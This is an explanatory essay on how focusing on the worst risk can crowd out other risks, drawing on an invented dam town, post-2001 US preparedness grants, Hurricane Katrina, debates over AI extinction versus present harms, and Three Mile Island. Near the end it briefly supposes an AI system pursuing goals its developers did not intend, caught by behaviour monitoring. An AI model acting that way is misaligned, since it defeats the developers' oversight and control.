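# How concentrating on the worst risk can worsen other risks, and how to balance a safety budget

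## What the argument claims

Anyone who manages several dangers at once has to divide effort among them, and a common rule is to deal with the worst one first. American nuclear regulators of the 1970s followed something like this rule: they concentrated their safety reviews on the largest pipe breaks that a reactor could suffer. In March 1979 a small leak, through a valve that had stuck open, led to severe core damage at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators had paid too little attention to leaks of that size. (Other things went wrong too. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations by the audit office of the US Congress, lists poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures among the causes.)

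The general argument is that concentrating on the worst danger can leave people less safe overall than dividing the same effort differently would. This broad version is hard to assess because it covers several claims that need different evidence.

### Terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an earthquake, a pipe break or a misused AI model. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines it in much the same way. It defines severity as the size of the harm, so severity does not include probability.

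Expected loss combines the two. To find it, list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its harm, and add the results:

expected loss = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + p₃ × h₃ + …

A building with a 1 in 10 chance each year of a fire that kills two people, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that kills fifty, has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25 deaths a year. Aven and colleagues also give a three-factor version: the probability that the hazard occurs, the probability that somebody or something is exposed to it, and the expected damage if both happen. This version is useful because a safety measure can act on any of the three. Engineers can strengthen a dam, a council can move houses out of the valley, and a siren can reduce the number of people who drown.

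Worst-case focus means giving the single most severe outcome priority over the others, whatever its probability. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies in health and environmental policy, uses "target risk" for the risk that a safety measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for one that the same measure creates or increases. A safety portfolio is the overall division of money, people and attention across hazards and measures. Complaints about worst-case focus are complaints about a portfolio or the design of a measure within it.

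### Three meanings of "the biggest risk"

Consider an invented town that lies below a dam, beside a river, in a cold climate.

| Hazard | Chance in a given year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| River flood | 1 in 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Ice storm | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The dam collapse is the worst case, the ice storm is the most probable, and the river flood has the largest expected loss, twenty times that of the dam. A town councillor who calls for action on "the biggest risk" could mean any of the three, and people who disagree about priorities sometimes just mean different things by the phrase.

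The worst case is also partly a matter of choice. The dam could fail at night, during a festival, or in the same week as an ice storm. Each addition makes the scenario worse and less likely, and planners have to decide where to stop.

### Neglect, poor fit and creation

The mildest complaint about focusing on the worst risk is that other hazards get less effort than they should. The town spends nearly its whole safety budget on the dam and leaves the river bank unrepaired. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes this kind of complaint about AI, arguing that exclusive attention to existential risks (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) misses slower damage, such as declining shared prosperity and impaired learning, which can also build up into a catastrophe.

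Poor fit is a problem with a plan's design. In this case, the town has an evacuation plan, but it is designed for a dam collapse and sends everyone out along the valley road within twenty minutes. In an ordinary river flood, the valley road goes under water first. A plan with a slower, higher route would work better in this more common emergency, and spending more on the existing plan (wider lanes, better signs) would not help.

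The strongest claim is that the safeguard itself creates a hazard. Suppose the dam's operators keep the reservoir low by releasing so much water each autumn that they sometimes flood the lower streets. Those floods would not happen without the safeguard. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI, that some techniques meant to prevent a takeover by giving developers fine-grained control over a model's behaviour may also make the model more useful to people who intend harm.

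Medicine has long had names for the two ends of this range. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, distinguishes triage, in which care for one patient takes time and supplies away from another, from iatrogenesis, in which the treatment itself injures the patient. Neglect corresponds to triage and creation to iatrogenesis. Triage results from scarcity, whereas iatrogenesis would remain even if medicine were free and every patient received it. A larger budget can therefore fix neglect but cannot, by itself, remove a hazard that the safeguard creates.

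### The test of total expected loss

Giving a hazard little effort is a mistake only if the same total effort, divided differently, could have lowered total expected loss. The neglect alone does not show a mistake, because setting any priority means neglecting something. A town that put the river first, for example, would neglect the dam.

In the invented town, the three hazards together cause 2.6 expected deaths a year. Suppose the council has one million dollars and three ways to spend it. Work on the spillway would halve the chance of a dam collapse, saving 0.05 expected deaths a year. Raising part of the river bank would cut flood deaths by a tenth, saving 0.2. Gritting the roads and visiting elderly residents would prevent 60% of deaths in ice storms, saving 0.3. The total would fall to 2.55, 2.4 or 2.3 respectively. A council that picks the dam fails the test, because the ice-storm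 measures would bring the total 0.25 lower.

A council that picks the river also falls short, though by a smaller margin, even though the river has the largest expected loss. The choice should depend on marginal risk reduction, which is how much the next unit of effort lowers expected loss, and a large hazard may take a lot of effort to reduce. "Work on the largest expected loss" is therefore not a safe replacement for "work on the worst case".

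The result also depends heavily on the chance of a dam collapse, which is the least certain number in the table. If the true chance is 6 in 100,000 a year rather than 1 in 100,000, the spillway saves as much as the winter measures do, and if it is higher than that, the council was right to put the dam first. The dam's record is too short to measure such a small chance directly. A critic who applies the test to a real portfolio has to defend an estimate for the rare event as well as for the common ones, and an error of a factor of six in the estimate for the rare event would not be surprising.

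Expected loss is also a limited measure. Aven and colleagues caution that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk "but not otherwise". Of two portfolios with the same expected loss, one may lead to a single death most years, and the other to no deaths for centuries and then the destruction of the town. Someone who thinks the second pattern is worse than its expected loss suggests can accept every figure above and still choose the spillway. That choice is a judgement about values, and the test shows that it results in 0.25 more expected deaths a year.

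### What each claim would need as evidence

A claim that focusing on one risk neglects others requires an estimate of what the effort would have achieved elsewhere, and some reason to believe it would have gone there. A council that spends less on the dam may return the money to taxpayers, and a dam engineer may be of little use in an ice storm.

In the 1990s a team at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis made a comparison of this kind, and NCPA, an American think tank, published an account by one of the team. The researchers gathered costs and effects for 185 life-saving measures in the United States, which together cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of these measures would have saved about 1,230,000. Judged by total loss, that is a very poor portfolio, at least if only years of life count (the comparison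 left out non-fatal injuries and damage to nature). It is much weaker evidence against focusing on the worst case. The team found no relationship between a measure's cost-effectiveness and how fully the country had adopted it, and lobbying, habit or the division of work among agencies could produce that pattern as easily as fear of catastrophe. A full case that worst-case focus leads to neglect needs evidence that this focus caused the shortfall.

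The natural way to test for poor fit is to compare two designs of similar cost in both the extreme case and the more common ones, and to measure how often each case occurs. Frequency matters because a design that does badly in some other situation may still be the best available if that situation hardly ever arises. In the reactor case, though, a 1974 federal study had already shown that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones in the design rules and could have the same consequences.

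A creation claim needs a causal path from the safeguard to the harm, and then a comparison of that harm with the good the safeguard does. Airbags show why both steps are necessary. Wiener cites figures that the US road-safety regulator published in 1997: since the 1980s, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The airbags clearly caused deaths, about one for every five lives saved on the passenger side. Deaths still fell overall, so the passenger airbag was better than no airbag. Whether it passes the stricter test depends on whether a different airbag could have saved the same adults and killed fewer children. Wiener suggests a "smart" design that would do both.

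Two common errors inflate creation claims. One is to count the whole of a new risk when only the increase matters. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites sometimes die in accidents, but Wiener points out that the relevant figure is how much their risk exceeds what they would have faced in another job. Wiener supports the study of countervailing risks but expects that some of the published examples are exaggerated. The other error is to leave out good side effects. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that analysts of risk trade-offs search for a regulation's hidden harms and ignore its hidden benefits. Their examples include limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which reduced air pollution as intended and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. A test of total expected loss has to count both good and bad side effects, so anyone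 who argues against a safeguard by listing only its harms has not applied the test.

### Why people put the worst case first

The obvious reason to concentrate on the worst risk is its severity. If a few extreme events account for most of the harm, average performance is a poor guide to safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues on these grounds that research on aligning AI systems must bound worst-case outcomes, especially because some of the danger comes from adversaries who look for weak points. Another reason is that the worst harm may be irreversible. A town can recover from an ice storm and prepare better for the next one, but it can't do that after a disaster that nobody survives.

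Fear also plays a part, and it is harder to defend. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it is and lose sight of how likely it is. Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a bad outcome. To avoid a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The experiment shows that a ninety-nine-fold difference in probability can have very little effect on what people say they will pay, but the shock was hypothetical and the stakes were small, so it provides little direct evidence about how a regulator sets a budget. Sunstein allows one important exception, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities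 at all. People may then do well to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The last reason is the belief that a design that survives the worst hazard will survive lesser ones. This is often true. A wall that holds back five metres of water will hold back three. But the belief can be wrong when the lesser hazard differs in kind, not just in size. The President's Commission found that reactor designers and regulators thought they need not worry much about small breaks if they could control a large one. A large break develops so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, but a small one may develop slowly, and its outcome may depend on what the operators do.

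## Limited money and attention

Crowding out occurs when effort on one hazard displaces effort on others that need the same money, staff or time. It can lead an organisation to neglect a hazard without anyone deciding to. Crowding out tends to begin with a shock, such as an attack or an accident, that makes one hazard dominate public debate. Legislators respond by providing money that recipients may spend only on that hazard. Local bodies, which often have little money of their own, apply for it and plan their training and purchases to fit its rules. Some years later they are much better prepared for that hazard, but their readiness for others has grown more slowly or has fallen.

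Whether spending on other risks falls or only grows more slowly depends largely on whether the new money is extra. Suppose a dam fails in another valley, and the national government offers the invented town from the previous section $3 million for dam safety. The river bank loses no money, because the town would not otherwise have received the $3 million. But the town has only one emergency manager, who spends the autumn on the application and the winter on dam drills, and the flood plan goes out of date. The town is now less ready for a flood, even though its safety budget has grown. Someone looking only at the dam's share of the budget could not tell whether this had happened.

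### American preparedness after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government's role in emergency preparedness was mostly to help before and after large natural disasters. Over the next four years, federal agencies awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, primarily to prepare for terrorism. Both points come from GAO's *Homeland Security*, an audit from July 2005, the month before Hurricane Katrina.

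The audit makes it possible to follow the money from the law to the fire station. Congress wrote terrorism into the terms of the three largest grant programmes for first responders (police, fire and medical crews, among others). A presidential directive of December 2003 then told the new Department of Homeland Security to prepare for all hazards, meaning any kind of emergency, but to put special emphasis on terrorism. By fiscal 2005 the grants looked like this:

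| Grant programme | Main purpose | Fiscal 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grant | Terrorism | about $1.1 billion |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | Terrorism | $885 million |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | Terrorism | $400 million |
| Assistance to Firefighters | All hazards | $715 million |
| Emergency Management Performance Grant | All hazards | $180 million |
| Smaller programmes | All hazards | $65 million |

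The terrorism programmes received almost $2.4 billion, almost three-quarters of the total, and the all-hazards programmes received about $960 million. In fiscal 2001 the two largest terrorism programmes together had received only about $130 million.

All-hazards funding also rose substantially between 2001 and 2005, though more slowly than terrorism funding. Up to that point, the grants fit the milder result, in which other hazards gain less than the dominant one. For 2006, however, the administration proposed cutting all-hazards programmes by a quarter, to about $720 million, while giving terrorism programmes about $2.6 billion. Most of the cut would have come from grants to fire departments.

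Planning followed a similar pattern. The Department built its national preparedness goal on 15 emergency scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks. It did not rank the scenarios by risk because, it said, their only purpose was to identify what responders must be able to do.

GAO also interviewed staff at 69 first responder departments in ten states. Of the 39 that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these were focused on all hazards. Thirty-seven departments wanted more freedom to spend grants on the events most likely in their area, and officials at ten departments said they were much more likely to face hurricanes, floods or wildfires than a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction. GAO did not choose the departments at random and warns against generalising from them. Grant recipients also usually want fewer conditions, so their complaints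 are better evidence of how the programmes worked than of any harm they did.

Fear of the worst case does not explain the whole pattern either. Congress guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the largest grant package of fiscal 2005, and these minimums accounted for 40% of the total. If the government had cared only about the most destructive attack, it would have sent much of that money to the most likely targets instead.

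### Capabilities that serve every hazard

The same audit provides the best evidence against the charge of neglect. The Department had listed 36 capabilities that communities need in a major emergency, and GAO found that 30 of them applied to natural and accidental disasters as well as terrorism. These included all three recovery capabilities and all 21 response capabilities, such as evacuation, firefighting and emergency medical care. The main exception was prevention, where all five capabilities applied only to terrorism, since hurricanes, unlike some terrorist plots, can't be stopped.

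All-hazards capabilities reduce crowding out because a community can buy them with money meant for one hazard and use them against others. Suppose that for a million dollars the invented town could train and equip a rescue team that prevents 5% of flood deaths, 20% of ice storm deaths and 1% of dam collapse deaths. The team would prevent 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.001, or about 0.2 expected deaths a year. That is four times as many as the spillway work would prevent, and almost all of them would be from floods and ice storms. A council with a grant for dam emergencies would do well to spend it on the team, if the rules allow.

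State and local officials in the United States also told GAO that they had found uses in other emergencies for most of the equipment and training they received. One wanted to keep equipment from "rotting on the shelf", and others pointed out that crews stay competent with tools they use every day. For fiscal 2005, the Department encouraged this practice, which it called dual use.

But the figure of 30 out of 36 counts only kinds of capability, not how much of each the grants bought or how well it would work in a flood. GAO noted that it was hard to assess what the grants had achieved at all, because there were no comparable standards for responders' performance. A broad category can also leave out what a particular disaster requires. The Department's list included search and rescue in collapsed structures, which is useful after a bombing or an earthquake. But when Katrina flooded New Orleans,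 the federal urban search and rescue teams had no water rescue capability, according to *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on the hurricane.

### What the Katrina inquiries blamed

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast at the end of August 2005, and the federal response was slow and badly organised. The congressional inquiries gave a more complicated account of the failure than the many people who have since treated it as proof that a government preoccupied with terrorism had left the country exposed to severe weather. The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General came closest to the popular view, finding that a focus on terrorism had left the Department unable to deal with the aftermath, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006).

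*A Failure of Initiative*, the report of a House select committee, gives concrete examples of how grant rules hindered preparation for natural disasters. Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people from floods, but his request was refused. In Alabama, officials said that funding restrictions forced them to include a terrorist threat in almost all of the roughly 50 exercises the state ran or joined each year, although they thought natural disasters were far more likely.

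Both examples are less damaging than they first look. The Alabama officials also said that all emergencies involve largely the same procedures, such as evacuation, shelter and coordination between governments, and the committee observed that the terrorist element of an exercise could be little more than a pretext. On equipment, a former federal grants official, Suzanne Mencer, replied that the rules let a city buy something for a natural disaster if it would also help in an attack. Her former colleague Tim Beres said that in fiscal 2004 the grants had paid for more than $1 billion of dual-use equipment. About $925 million of that bought communications equipment that agencies could share, which would be valuable in any disaster. Another $140 million bought chemical protection suits, which seem much less useful in a flood. The committee itself found that a terrorism requirement did not rule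 out dual use.

A better example of crowding out is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters and joined the Department in 2003. Its national emergency response teams go to a disaster and set up a joint command with state officials. According to the Senate committee, each team had 125 to 175 members after the 2001 attacks and about 25 by the time of Katrina. The team that went to New Orleans was new, lacked equipment and had never trained together. The Department had turned down FEMA's requests for $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal 2004 and another $100 million in fiscal 2005 for better response teams and a plan to house disaster victims. Over the same period, it moved FEMA's preparedness grants to an office with a background in law enforcement and terrorism prevention. The committee judged this move a mistake because the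 people who would respond to a disaster were no longer involved in preparing for it.

These events are what one would expect if counterterrorism had crowded out other work. In April 2005 Dave Liebersbach, then president of the National Emergency Management Association, had warned a House subcommittee that, on its current course, the country would fail if it faced another hurricane season like 2004's in five years' time. But the inquiries did not trace FEMA's missing money to counterterrorism. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said that the agency's core operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since it joined the Department. Senior officials disputed this, and told the House committee that the transfers reflected functions that had moved elsewhere, the costs of starting the Department and unspent funds.

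The inquiries also found causes that had little to do with terrorism. The Senate committee put much of the blame on FEMA's leaders, most of whom had little experience in emergency management, and on a vacancy rate of 15 to 20%. It also recalled that a review after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had called FEMA "a patient in triage" and made similar criticisms of its leadership and funding, at a time when terrorism was not the top priority. The agency then improved under an experienced director, which suggests that management made a large difference.

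The Coast Guard belonged to the same department as FEMA and was subject to the same priorities. *Federal Preparations*, another chapter of the Senate report, found that the Coast Guard had nevertheless prepared well, because it had well-exercised hurricane plans and was willing to send help without waiting for requests. The emphasis on terrorism therefore cannot have been enough by itself to ruin an agency's readiness for hurricanes. It may still have made matters worse at an agency that was already weak, as the evidence on FEMA's teams and grants suggests.

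The effects of the grants themselves are less clear. In *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, Jenkins (2006), GAO's director for homeland security issues, told a California commission that GAO knew "relatively little" about how states and localities had used their federal money or assessed its effects. Without that information, nobody can estimate how much of the terrorism money helped in the hurricane. Congress also might not have given a similar sum for floods if the attacks had never happened.

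Katrina is also a difficult case to use against worst-case focus because it was itself close to a worst case. Hurricane Pam, an official exercise in 2004, had predicted that flooding from a catastrophic storm at New Orleans might kill as many as 60,000 people. Several FEMA officials told the Senate committee that the agency could handle small and medium-sized disasters but not very large ones. In *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Carafano (2006) read the House, Senate and White House inquiries as showing above all that the country had paid too little attention to catastrophes. On this reading, planners had concentrated on one kind of extreme event and neglected another, and a sensible worst-case planner might well have put a New Orleans hurricane near the top of the list. Congress later restored some of the functions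 FEMA had lost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*.

### Whether worries compete

Attention is harder to measure than grant money, and the total isn't necessarily fixed. A frightening story about one hazard may make people less concerned about others, or it may get them interested in the whole subject.

The dispute is especially lively over AI. In 2023 the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said that people worried about an AI apocalypse obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar* quotes both pieces to dispute them. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* quotes an earlier article in which the economist Daron Acemoglu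 similarly argued that the way to deal with AI's harms was to recognise those it already causes and stop worrying about evil superintelligence.

Critics have suggested why the risk of extinction might get more attention than it deserves. One researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about but do not make it the greatest risk. More recently, Acemoglu pointed to social media, saying in Fortune (2026) that people tend to escalate everything because escalation gets attention, and that AI has become one of the topics they escalate. Both observations help explain why dramatic risks are prominent, but they do not show that present harms would get more attention if dramatic risks got less.

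The blogger Scott Alexander questioned that step in 2021, in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, by applying the same reasoning to other subjects. Hardly anyone says that people should stop worrying about police brutality and worry instead about police who fake evidence, because each concern tends to strengthen the other. Nor do people say that concern about nuclear war should give way to concern about a current civil war, or planning for pandemics to treating pneumonia. In economists' terms, two worries may be complements, where more of one increases the other, or substitutes, where more of one reduces the other. Alexander saw no good reason to think that near-term and long-term worries about AI were a rare pair of substitutes.

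The claim that people hardly ever argue this way is too strong. In early 2020, for example, plenty of commentators said the public should worry about flu rather than the new coronavirus. Attention is also sometimes fixed, as when a legislature has limited hours for debate. Alexander is more useful on money, because he considers who controls each budget. A charity with a fund for disability must choose between researching cures and supporting people who are disabled now, so those two causes compete. But Alexander expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, stopped supporting work on long-term AI risk, it would turn to nuclear war, pandemics or other existential risks, not to unemployment or biased algorithms.

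If this is right, money for preventing an AI catastrophe mostly competes with money for preventing other catastrophes. People who work on pandemics would then have more reason to complain about crowding out than people who work on algorithmic bias. But this depends on the funder. A government agency or a company's safety team may have to cover both long-term and present harms from one budget, so the two can compete directly, much as floods and terrorism did in the American grants.

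### Testing the distraction claim on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through the online panel Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

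One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

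The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, but the evidence for it was weaker. If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should also lower people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
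|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value allows for the 69 hypotheses in the studies, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if this value is below 0.05. Only the first row meets that threshold, and its effect is in the opposite direction from distraction. People who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well.

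The sixth row shows a possible distraction effect. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate was slightly positive. The unadjusted P value for that estimate, 0.45, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which leaves room for a small distraction effect on perceived impact, but not for one as large as the second study suggested. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

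Across the groups in the third study, people also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact. Extinction did not dominate public concern about AI to begin with, at least among people who answer online surveys.

The experiments measured only the effect of five headlines read in one sitting, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The ratings in the table also let people give everything a high rating, so they cannot show what anyone would give up if forced to choose.

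### What a survey cannot settle

A more basic problem is that governments and funders do not base their budgets on surveys of public concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction of individuals, but says that they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible.

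The American grants show that money can go mainly to one risk while people worry more about others. Four years after the attacks, many of the responders GAO interviewed were still more worried about floods, fires and hurricanes than about terrorism. A survey of their concerns would have found little sign that terrorism had distracted them from other hazards, yet almost three-quarters of the grant money went to terrorism programmes because Congress had written the rules that way. The same could happen in AI policy, even if public concern about present harms stayed high, if a legislature passed one law on catastrophic risks and then had no time left for another on discrimination or fraud, or if students chose research topics according to which grants were available.

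The closest equivalent to GAO's figures would be a breakdown by hazard of AI safety grants, research papers and developers' safety frameworks (the rules that companies publish for testing and controlling their models). Surveys of experts can't replace this breakdown, because experts' concerns can also differ from what they work on. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and only 26.8% of them put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns.

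Such a breakdown would be hard to interpret for the same reasons as the American grants. Some AI safety work addresses several risks at once, as an all-hazards capability does. A method for monitoring a model's behavior might catch both a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend and a user attempting fraud, and counting it under only one of these would make the portfolio look narrower than it is. A company's framework may also name a hazard on which the company spends little. And a large share for catastrophic risks would not show that other work had lost resources, because the total might have grown, as it did in the American grants between 2001 and 2005.

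Changes in spending over time would be better evidence than shares in a single year. If Alexander is right, when a large funder enters or leaves work on AI catastrophes, spending on pandemics and nuclear war should move in the opposite direction, and spending on present harms from AI should hardly change. The critics would have a much stronger case if money for present harms fell each time money for work on AI catastrophes rose, while the total stayed about the same.

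## Designing for one extreme accident: nuclear reactors

A bigger safety budget does little good if engineers have designed a safeguard for the wrong emergency. Nuclear power is a well-documented example, because American regulators specified an accident and designers sized much of the plant to survive it.

In most power reactors, water carries heat away from the fuel. The fuel has to stay under water even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive material inside it keeps decaying and producing heat. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a broken pipe or a stuck-open valve faster than the ordinary pumps can replace it. Emergency pumps then inject more water, and a strong containment building holds in radioactive material that escapes from the reactor.

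### The largest pipe

A design-basis accident is an accident that regulations require a plant to withstand. For the emergency cooling of American reactors, the most demanding has been the double-ended guillotine break, in which the largest coolant pipe breaks completely and instantly, and water pours from both ends. Regulators adopted it in the 1970s, when engineers knew little about how cracks grow in pipes and had hardly any operating experience, as Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory. The regulators reasoned that a plant that could survive this break could survive any real pipe failure.

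The guillotine break determined the size of the emergency pumps, their water tanks and the diesel generators that power them. It also set the pressure that the containment had to hold and required heavy steel restraints to keep a severed pipe from whipping about.

The rules required each plant's owner to calculate the effects of small breaks as well as large ones, in different places. In those calculations, the largest break typically leaves the least margin. In a typical large reactor, according to Weaver and colleagues, the metal tubes around the fuel reach 1,870°F in a guillotine break and 1,167°F in a small one, against a limit of 2,200°F. By these figures, a plant that is ready for a guillotine break has plenty of margin for a small one, but the figures hold only if the emergency pumps start and people leave them running.

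Designers can safely rely on an enveloping case if every demand on the plant grows with the size of the break. A larger break needs more water per minute, but it tends to need less human judgement. Automatic equipment has to handle a large break because it happens fast, whereas a slow leak leaves operators to decide, from ambiguous readings, what to switch on or off. A small break may therefore be the worst case for the operators, even though the largest break is the worst case for the pumps.

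Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good". Leaving operators out of the safety analysis had therefore seemed cautious. Leaving them out is cautious only if they cannot make the accident worse, for example by turning off the emergency cooling.

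### What happened at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as intended. The pressure fell, but the valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

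The emergency pumps came on automatically. But the operators had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressuriser, at a set level, and they worried that the whole system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then out of the water for long periods, and the core was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that if the operators had not cut the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

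The control room made the leak hard to recognise. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Instruments showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but none showed directly that the water was hot enough to boil at that pressure. The written procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not say that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed a second valve, the block valve.

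The President's Commission traced the regulators' neglect of such leaks to a "preoccupation" with large breaks, and said the control room's faults were "perhaps" due to the same cause. It also found poor training and a habit of equating regulatory compliance with safety, either of which could arise in an industry that wasn't fixated on large breaks.

### What people already knew about small breaks

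The Reactor Safety Study, the 1974 federal study that found small breaks much more likely than large ones, had been available in its final version since 1975. But the NRC had not used it systematically when reviewing designs. By 1979, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within that time.

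There had also been a near miss in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Its operators also interfered with the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at only 9% power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. In a memorandum, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the companies running the plants before the accident, which happened 13 months after the memorandum.

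One member of the President's Commission, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, thought its report overstated the novelty of the accident. In a *Supplemental View*, he agreed that small breaks needed more analysis and planning, but pointed out that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. The near miss supports his point, because the information existed and the failure was largely in getting it to the people who needed it.

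Pigford also disputed a finding about hydrogen. When the plant applied for its licence, its owner said, and the NRC agreed, that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment for weeks after a large break. In the accident, overheated fuel cladding reacted with steam and produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to cause a burn or explosion inside the building. The President's Commission treated this as an effect that the emphasis on large breaks had missed. Pigford replied that an analysis of a break of any size would predict a lot of hydrogen if it assumed that somebody had cut the cooling water as severely as in the accident. Pigford seems right about the physics. The licensing review could discount early hydrogen because it assumed that the cooling would keep running, and that assumption is much less safe when operators have hours to intervene.

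Designing for a large break also helped somewhat at Three Mile Island. According to Weaver and colleagues, the guillotine break was originally a basis for sizing containments, and the plant's containment withstood the hydrogen burn. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped into the environment, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. Pigford cites staff analyses concluding that the building would have protected the public even if the core had melted. The containment was built for the extreme accident and worked well in a smaller one, as the enveloping assumption predicts for a thick wall.

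The main argument against the NRC's priorities is that the missing measures were cheap. The President's Commission judged that a few inexpensive changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage, and the Babcock & Wilcox engineer had asked for little more than a clear instruction. An estimate prepared for the Commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, and more if not. The measures were missing more for lack of attention than of money, so regulators could have lowered total expected loss without weakening any large-break safeguard.

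### Starting a diesel engine in ten seconds

The large-break scenario also determined how fast the emergency diesel generators had to start. These engines, roughly 5,000 to 10,000 horsepower each, supply the electricity for cooling the core if a plant loses its outside power. Most reactors have at least two. Safety analyses had to allow for a pipe break and a loss of outside power at the same time, and a guillotine break would empty the reactor so fast that the pumps would need electricity almost at once. In *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study*, Beckjord (1989), the NRC's research director, describes the resulting test, which required the engine to reach full speed in 10 to 12 seconds and full load in 30 to 45.

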